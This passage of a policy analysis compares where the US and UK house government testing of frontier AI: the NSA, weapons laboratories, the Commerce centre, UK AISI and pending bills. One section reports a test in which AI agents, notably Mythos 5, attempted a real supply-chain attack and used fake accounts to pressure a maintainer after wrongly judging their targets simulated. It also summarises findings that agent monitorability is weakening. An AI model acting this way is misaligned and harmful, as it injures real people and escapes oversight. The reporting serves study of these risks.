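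The three lead agencies are not equally prepared for this work. According to Horizon, the Treasury was not a major leader on AI policy before 2026, and CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director. The order also provides no new funding. The NSA has one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber experts, so it probably does most of the technical work, regardless of which agencies the order names as leaders.

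### The NSA's security centre

The NSA already had an AI Security Center, which it now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its main job is to protect AI systems, above all those that the military and its suppliers use. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines this as protecting them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, trick the model into a harmful action or get it to reveal a secret. Mjölnir tests for similar weaknesses, whereas the benchmark in the executive order measures how much damage a model could do to others.

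NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, gave the centre the further task of helping willing companies secure their technology, for example against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This work could include joint red-teaming, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. The memorandum also gives the Department of Energy several tasks, including an AI "test range" for national security. The White House has therefore not left the department out of AI security altogether, despite its absence from section 3. The NSA's centre also works with the Commerce centre on evaluations, according to press reports that Horizon cites, so the two kinds of institution are less separate than the order suggests.

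### The framework since August 2026

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including those three and Microsoft. The White House has kept the text secret, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the briefings.

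Those people told reporters that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, sources told Axios that it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Even if the classified benchmark contains a precise threshold, it has not given the companies much certainty.

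The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding these models. The exclusion is odd for security reasons, since nobody can recall published weights. But the best open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to volunteer for a review by American intelligence. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point to Axios, calling the framework the wrong tool for models like Kimi K3 and Qwen. The NSA can download and test such models without permission, but only after their release.

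The government has not published a list of participants. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for government review in June, when the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to all models but did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

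"Access" can also mean that the NSA uses a model for its own work. The agency has been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Using AI and testing it overlap more here than in a science laboratory, because staff who hack with a model learn how dangerous it is. Using models this way also gives the agency mixed motives, since it may want a model for its own operations and also have to judge whether that model is too dangerous for others.

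On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, making voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The promises concern the companies' own checks, and there are no reports that they changed the NSA's benchmark or the 30-day access. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

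The NSA may have more influence in practice than the order gives it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" under something like "a secret regulatory regime".

His main example concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps passwords and bank transfers private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three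 did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

The companies' statement supports the part of the story about encryption. The claim about rejected models is harder to assess, because VandeHei doesn't name the models or the legal authority the administration used. The administration may not have needed legal authority. A source told Axios in August that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a company that hopes for federal contracts and fears export controls has good reason to agree to a quiet request. If VandeHei is right, the NSA can affect when a model is released, although no published rule gives it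 that role.

VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. The claim seems right about encryption, since the NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers, but it is too strong about red-teaming, which NNSA did with Claude for about a year and the Commerce centre has also done. Even on encryption, the NSA's experts could judge how serious the first warning was, but they depended on the companies to give it.

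The table sets these programmes beside the nuclear testing.

| Domain | Testing body | Classified or open | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons knowledge | NNSA, with Anthropic | Classified | Accuracy of a classifier on synthetic prompts; no red-teaming results |
| Attacks on AI models in the energy sector | Livermore (Mjölnir) | Open to energy companies and researchers | Description of the tests; no results for named models |
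| Language models and agents in power systems | Livermore (Stormbreaker) | Open to energy companies and other organisations | Description of the methods; no results for named models |
| Novices using AI in a biology laboratory | Los Alamos, with OpenAI | Open | Short summary without figures |
| Cyber skills of frontier models | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Classified | The executive order; no benchmark, framework or results |

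## The case for putting AI expertise in security institutions

Most of the AI testing at the weapons laboratories and the NSA depends on executive orders, voluntary agreements or a laboratory's own research budget, so it could easily stop. Some legislators, officials and analysts want to give this work a permanent place in security institutions. Since 2024, members of Congress have introduced three bills that would put some of it in the Department of Energy by law.

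### The argument in four steps

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI involve classified knowledge, so the government needs people with clearances to test for them.
2. The national laboratories already have these people, along with secure computers and decades of experience in testing dangerous technology.
3. Both parties pay for the nuclear mission, whoever is president.
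4. AI expertise in the laboratories will therefore outlast any one administration.

Legislators mostly talk about secrecy and the laboratories' existing strengths, but funding is another reason someone might prefer a laboratory, even to a civilian institute with equally good staff.

The argument that testers need classified knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the information needed to check a model's answers is Restricted Data. Some people who want a civilian agency to set the rules accept part of this argument. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set safety standards for frontier models. A committee aide told Roll Call, in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), that testing for help with nuclear or biological weapons "might be something where you need national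 security expertise". The aide thought outside testers might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

The claim covers only some of the work, because testers don't always need secret information to write the questions or grade the answers. They clearly need it for bomb design and probably need some for hacking. But Active Site ran its virus-synthesis trial without classified material, and a researcher without a clearance can check whether a model lied about what it did.

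The findings at the start of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, give the fullest account of what the laboratories offer. According to the findings, the 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and NNSA has both classified supercomputers for stockpile stewardship and the world's foremost datasets on nuclear deterrence. Senator Joe Manchin, one of the bill's two sponsors, called the laboratories "ready and able" in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *New Senate Bill Aims to Advance AI at Energy Dept*. The Energy Sciences Coalition, in its *Statement in Support of the Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. The coalition represents scientists at universities, companies and the laboratories, many of whom could have expected to benefit from the bill's funding.

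The 40,000 figure includes particle physicists and battery chemists, few of whom have presumably tested a frontier model. The bill would also have required the department to hire and train at least 500 new researchers to meet the demand for AI talent, so its sponsors evidently did not think the existing staff were enough. It would be more useful to know how many laboratory employees can test a frontier model, and whether AI companies will keep giving them models to test.

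One could test the claim about funding by comparing the laboratories' budgets before and after the White House changed parties. But a steady nuclear budget helps AI testing only if some of the money goes to it. *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, a section of the U.S. Code, limits NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions, which are unlikely to include studying how AI affects jobs.

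Both parties have supported AI at the laboratories more generally. In July 2024, under President Biden, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) announced a roadmap for FASST, an initiative to build powerful scientific AI systems with its 17 laboratories. Two years later, the Trump administration announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission across many agencies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Both programmes mainly involve using AI, so they are weak evidence that either party would keep paying people to look for the dangers of AI.

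Even if both parties always fund nuclear weapons, a laboratory could keep its weapons designers and drop a small AI team. The best evidence on whether AI teams will last would therefore be what happened to the laboratories' other new tasks when budgets or presidents changed, and whether AI testing survived the change of administration in January 2025. NNSA's red-teaming of Claude continued after that change, but this is evidence from only one programme and one change of administration.

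### Three bills

None of the three bills has become law. They differ most in whether companies must take part and in how many kinds of danger the laboratories would look for.

| | Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Joe Manchin (independent) and Lisa Murkowski (Republican) | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Sara Jacobs (Democrat) |
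| Introduced | July 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who must take part | No company | Developers and owners of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years |
| Risks covered | Weapons, malware, deception, autonomy and others relevant to the department | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, scheming, civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear risks |
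| Who gets the results | Congress, every year | The developer, and Congress every year | Congress, every year |
| Expiry | None, but the original version authorised money for only five years | Seven years after enactment | After seven years |
| Status | Lapsed in January 2025 | No vote by mid-September 2026 | In committee |

The Department of Energy AI Act was mainly a science bill. The original version authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for a programme that included datasets, computers, AI models and at least eight research centres at the laboratories. Risk testing was one part of the programme and had no budget of its own. The department would have listed the ways AI could be dangerous, evaluated those risks and worked to reduce them, in consultation with the NSA, the Commerce Department and others. It would have sought partnerships with companies but could not have required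 them to hand over a model.

The version that left committee in November 2024 dropped the $2.4 billion and named no other sum for the AI programme. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*. One of the bill's findings cited Biden's main executive order on AI as a basis for the department's role. Trump rescinded that order two months after the committee acted, which illustrates why supporters want a statute.

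Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would compel companies to take part in a testing programme, which the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. Developers would have to give the department a model's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could sell or release an advanced model, even as a free download, without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

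The bill defines a model as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need nearly four months. Developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computation, so a fixed threshold may eventually fail to cover a dangerous model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution.

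The tests have no pass mark, so a company that takes part and provides what the department requests may release its model whatever the testers find. An Energy Secretary who disliked the programme could request very little from companies, so the law would only partly protect the work from politics.

After the tests, each developer would receive a formal report on the risks. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year. The department would also have to propose ways, including "potential nationalization", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill does not require the department to publish any results, and even the independent assessments it calls for would be classified.

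The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If it began in early 2027, it would still outlast the inaugurations of 2029 and 2033. Funding is a more immediate problem. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money, so the department would presumably have to pay for the tests out of its existing budget.

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), which reported the letter, also described strong opposition. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections, and Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later, broader bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled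 in the Senate (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The Senate sent the bill for the Department of Energy's programme to the Commerce Committee. This is awkward for the bill's sponsors because the committee's senior Democrat, Cantwell, has already backed a civilian alternative. Her framework relies on NIST for standards, and earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a separate bill to give the Commerce centre a basis in law.

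The third bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would put a nuclear evaluation programme under NNSA to test for what the bill calls an "AI nuclear incident". Deseret News (2026) reports that this includes helping someone unlawfully acquire a nuclear weapon, generating Restricted Data, and scheming that relates to nuclear weapons or facilities. It also includes losing control of a nuclear facility, so NNSA would have to evaluate more than the information a chatbot can provide.

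The ATOMIC Act applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Deseret News reports that developers can also qualify by using enough computing power. It gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but this is probably a slip for the total used in training. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. The sponsors' announcement does not mention a penalty for refusing.

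Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, defended the focus on large companies by arguing that many smaller ones train their models on the outputs of larger companies' models, so testing the large models would effectively cover the rest. This is only partly convincing. Testing the original may indicate what knowledge a copy could contain, but the copy may lack the same safeguards, and the smaller company can add its own training data.

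The ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a science policy tracker, lists no action since the bill's introduction. Like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Disagreements among supporters

Maloy and Jacobs want the laboratories to test for nuclear risks, while Hawley and Blumenthal want the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, to examine a much wider range of issues. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, lists their concerns as national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

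The argument from classified knowledge weakens as the remit broadens. An economist does not need a clearance to study whether AI is putting people out of work, and a weapons designer has no special insight into that question. A better reason to give the department these tasks might be that its testers would hold the code and weights of very valuable models, which a weapons laboratory is well equipped to guard. That could justify running the tests there, but not keeping the findings about jobs secret.

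Supporters also disagree about whether testing should lead to regulation. Maloy told Deseret News that she wants to get the rules right and "not over-regulate", and Caprio said the programme was research and would not put guardrails on AI. Jacobs, who sponsors the same bill, calls its provisions "common-sense guardrails". Hawley wants more regulation, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News considers his testing bill itself a form of regulation, because it requires companies to provide information and fines those that refuse. Supporters who want tests before any rules can work with those who want tests as a basis for rules, but the first alarming result might divide them.

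There is also no agreement on which security institution should do the work. Executive Order 14409 relies on the NSA for cyber skills, whereas all three bills assign the work to the Department of Energy. Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists supports keeping the tests in secure facilities, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

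Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money but thinks it is manageable because the centres already have the necessary staff and buildings. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the AI companies.

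## The case for a civilian AI institute

The argument for security institutions is strongest for tests whose answers are secret. But many of the risks that worry people most, such as a model lying to its users or ignoring an instruction to stop, involve no secrets. Supporters of a civilian institute want the government to keep its main AI expertise somewhere that can study these risks openly. In the United States, they include legislators from both parties, a software trade association and OpenAI, and most of them are thinking of the Commerce centre.

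### What a civilian body can do more easily

A civilian institute can study a wider range of dangers. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber skills, and federal law limits NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions. The agencies involved have no obvious reason to study deception or loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Theo Bearman warns that a benchmark limited to cyber skills could leave the government unaware of other dangers, such as models that speed up AI research itself. Bearman wants the government to consider these dangers too when it decides which models count as covered frontier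 models. A civilian institute that already studied them could help the government do this.

A civilian institute can also publish its questions, methods and results, so that academics can repeat its tests and find mistakes. This matters because the field is young and people still disagree about how to test a model properly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Standards also have to be public because a company cannot build its product to meet a benchmark it is not allowed to read.

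A civilian institute could hire more easily because it would avoid the delays and citizenship rules that come with clearances. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the think tank's comments, complains that government hiring and clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy". The institute would still have to follow government hiring rules, which the contractors at the national laboratories largely avoid. It could also work more easily with foreign partners, since two institutes can share an unclassified test without negotiating access to each other's secrets.

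The last advantage is that a civilian institute would not have to weigh reporting security flaws against exploiting them. Suppose testers discover that a model can break into a common brand of router. A civilian tester would normally tell the manufacturer. An intelligence agency might also want to use the flaw against a foreign government, which works only until somebody fixes it. The NSA could easily face this choice, because it already uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. It also defends American networks, which gives it a reason to report flaws.

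A civilian institute can have conflicts of interest of its own. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and some critics told ABC News they feared that politics could lead the centre to tone down its findings to please the technology industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and companies have good reason to favour a tester that cannot regulate them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists reasonably hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", but housing the centre in a civilian agency does not guarantee them.

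Nuclear weapons remain an exception because a civilian institute cannot evaluate a bomb design by itself, as Cantwell's aide conceded. Most supporters therefore want a civilian centre that does its own work on unclassified risks and borrows people with security clearances for the rest.

### Agreements and evaluations at the Commerce centre

The Commerce centre has persuaded five leading American developers to let it test their models. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under President Biden, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a government spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms. The centre had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

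The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, along with joint research. The centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is a high total for an office with $10 million a year and no power to demand anything. Some covered unreleased models, so access to such models is not unique to security institutions.

The number is less informative about quality, because NIST announced it without listing the models or results, and an evaluation could mean anything from a quick set of questions to weeks of red-teaming. Axios mentions a published evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and a request for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Chinese models are a convenient subject for a public report, because anyone can download many of them and the centre has no partnership with their developers to protect.

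By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. A civilian institute can publish, but it or its superiors may decide not to. Britain is a better example of what supporters have in mind.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election.

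The new government did change the institute's name, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government also made clear that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

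The institute continued to work on loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, a minister warned in a statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks.

UK AISI has close ties to the security agencies. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had become the institute's interim director. Beaumont wants it to become "a lasting authority on AI security".

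AI Now objected that the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. This is a fair worry for anyone who values a civilian institute for having no operational interest in AI. But the partnerships give the institute access to security expertise while leaving it in a civilian ministry, so Britain has not had to choose between the two.

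UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute's budget probably helps it recruit. ABC News reports that the budget is about eight times that of the Commerce centre, which implies that UK AISI spends roughly $80 million a year.

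UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. Much of the institute's other work covers subjects that a weapons laboratory would probably not take up. The institute published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which measures whether an AI system admits to being an AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages, in both text and speech. The institute also made parts of its testing software open source. It announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a collaboration with Germany in June.

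In a public evaluation, UK AISI compared the cyber skills of leading open-weight models with those of closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This result helps governments estimate how long they have before a dangerous skill becomes freely available, but the White House's testing framework excludes open-weight models.

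### Uncomfortable findings in public

In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safety filters turned off, because a real attacker would have the same advantages. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and told the public a week later.

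In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

In October the institute published an investigation of why this had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in a simulation, studied the model's reasoning and questioned it about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models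 from other companies.

That last point is probably the most useful one for outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's written reasoning shows that it thought nobody was real. A developer might be tempted to dismiss such a result.

A second report followed on 2 December. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In May the institute had warned that this kind of oversight could become harder, and it then tracked the problem while testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

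None of this was good publicity for the institute or for the companies that give it their models. The institute published unflattering findings about Anthropic's model even though Anthropic had signed a partnership with the British government on the day the institute was renamed. Other researchers and developers can now look for the same behaviour in their own systems. They could not do this with NNSA's results on Claude, which remain secret.

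The incident also supports the case for housing this work in a weapons laboratory. A civilian institute let dangerous agents loose on the open internet, and a laboratory accustomed to isolated networks might have been more careful. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months and tightened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. But several other organisations had similar incidents, so the mistake was not unique to civilian government. This suggests that a civilian tester needs security experts close by, which is easier to arrange than moving the whole institute.

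### A statute for the Commerce centre

The obvious objection to a civilian institute is that politicians can easily cut it or change its purpose. The Commerce centre has had three names in three years, and the executive branch made each change. Supporters reply that the centre needs a basis in law. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop. Moving the work to a security agency would not solve that problem, since the NSA's role in testing frontier models also rests on an executive order that a president could revoke.

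The British institute survived a change of governing party as an ordinary part of a ministry, so a civilian institute can apparently last without special protection. But both governments wanted the institute, and a statute matters most when a new government doesn't want the institute it protects.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to provide one. In February 2026 Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced a Senate bill that would authorise the centre and create testbeds with the national laboratories (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed the bill and complained that UK AISI had ten times the centre's staff and funding. Another bill, in the House, has a section on the centre and has been in committee since 27 April, according to BillTrack50's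 *American Leadership in AI Act*.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has pushed hardest in the House. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given the centre a legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which made it much more controversial. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, but their announcement covers audits and incident reports and does not mention the centre.

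By then the centre had its own bill, Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, which the House Science Committee approved by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* lists no later action.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre within NIST, under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. As introduced, the bill would

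- let companies volunteer their models for classified and unclassified tests, including for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks
- let the centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries
- let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council
- authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

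The committee expanded the bill to include work on standards for AI agents, interpreting what happens inside a model, and AI systems that do AI research by themselves. These additions match the argument for a civilian institute more closely because they concern risks that would exist even if nobody misused a model.

The bill falls short of that argument in other ways. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not release a company's information without its consent. No federal or state government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The centre would have no regulatory power. The Commerce Secretary would still oversee the appointment of its director, so a Secretary who wanted the centre to publish little could legally arrange that.

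Money is another weakness. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte calls $20 million a year "insufficient" for the work the centre would have to do. He proposed $100 million, slightly more than the British budget, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Even the higher sum would only be an authorisation, so Congress would still have to vote each year to provide the money.

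The law would expire five years after enactment. If it passed this winter, it would still be in force at the presidential inauguration in January 2029 but not at the one in 2033. Like the ATOMIC Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

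## The case for dividing the work among several bodies

If one institution holds all of the government's AI expertise, a single political decision can disable it, and nobody outside knows enough to notice its mistakes. This is as true of a weapons laboratory as of a civilian institute. A third view is therefore that several bodies should each keep some of the people, tools, access and authority, so that the work can continue when one fails.

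The biology trials show why a second opinion is useful. Without Active Site's trial, outsiders would have only Los Alamos's more confident conclusion that AI helps novices.

### What extra testers add

Suppose a tester has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model that has it, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a model that doesn't. If three such testers work independently and one alarm is enough to flag a model, all three miss a dangerous model only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). But the chance of at least one false alarm about a harmless model rises to 27% (1 − 0.9^3).

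| Rule | Dangerous model missed | False alarm about a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Three testers, one alarm is enough | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three testers, two must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Extra testers help under either rule, but someone has to choose the rule before the testers disagree. The choice matters a great deal when companies take part voluntarily, because a company that faced false alarms on one in four releases might stop volunteering.

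### One model, three designs

Suppose a company has trained a model that seems unusually good at both hacking and chemistry, and wants to release it soon. There are at least three ways to divide the testing.

With a civilian hub, the company gives the model to the Commerce centre, whose staff run the unclassified tests. For questions they can't write or grade themselves, they borrow a hacking specialist from the NSA and a chemist from a national laboratory. These specialists run the classified tests on a classified network and report as much as they are allowed to, and the centre tells the company what to fix. TRAINS works roughly like this. The centre can cover both hacking and chemistry, but it cannot stop the model's release.

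In another design, the company takes its model to the NSA, which has a secret threshold for dangerous cyber skills. An independent contractor such as Lincoln Laboratory tests the model and writes a report, and the NSA's director decides. The director can overrule the contractor, but this leaves a written record of the disagreement that a congressional committee with clearances could ask about. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber skills, so another agency would have to assess the model's chemistry skills.

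The government can also write standards and leave the checking to private auditors. The company hires a firm to examine whether it tested for both dangers, whether its monitoring works and whether anyone acted on the warnings. The auditors check the company's controls more than the model itself, so they might correctly report that a chemistry filter works as described and still not know whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

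The designs examine different things, so a government could use all three at once.

### Contractors as a check on the NSA

Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a version of the design that uses a contractor, responds to the fact that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but they would presumably have to rely on the NSA's test results. A separate assessor could repeat the tests.

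Besides the MITRE and Carnegie Mellon centres, Liu suggests Lincoln Laboratory and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. The threshold would stay secret, but a hospital or power company could find out how to qualify.

FedRAMP, the model for the proposal, already divides the work for cloud services. An outside assessor documents a service's technical and management capabilities and attests that it is ready for the government's authorisation process, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Updates Readiness Assessment Report Guide, Templates for 3PAOs*. FedRAMP issues templates for these reports, so a cloud company can see what the assessor will look for, but an AI company could not see what a classified benchmark tests.

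The limits on the centres' outside work give good reason to think the centres are independent of AI companies. But Liu wants the centres to catch the NSA's mistakes, so their independence from the NSA matters more.

The *Master Government List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, shows who sponsors each centre. The Defense Department's research and engineering office sponsors Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE and Carnegie Mellon centres. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking the agency that supports it. Outsiders would also find this centre hard to judge. It has existed since 1956, but the Defense Department did not add it to the public list until October 1995, according to a note in the list.

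The other three are better candidates because they answer to a different office from the NSA. Their staff may well report honestly, and an unfavorable report about the NSA might not annoy their own sponsor. But the Secretary of Defense is above both offices and could overrule or silence them.

An assessor with a sponsor outside the Defense Department would be more independent. NIST, for example, sponsors the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in Maryland. However, MITRE runs that centre and five other federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), so two apparently separate assessors could have the same employer. A Department of Energy laboratory would avoid both problems, but it would need enough people who understand hacking.

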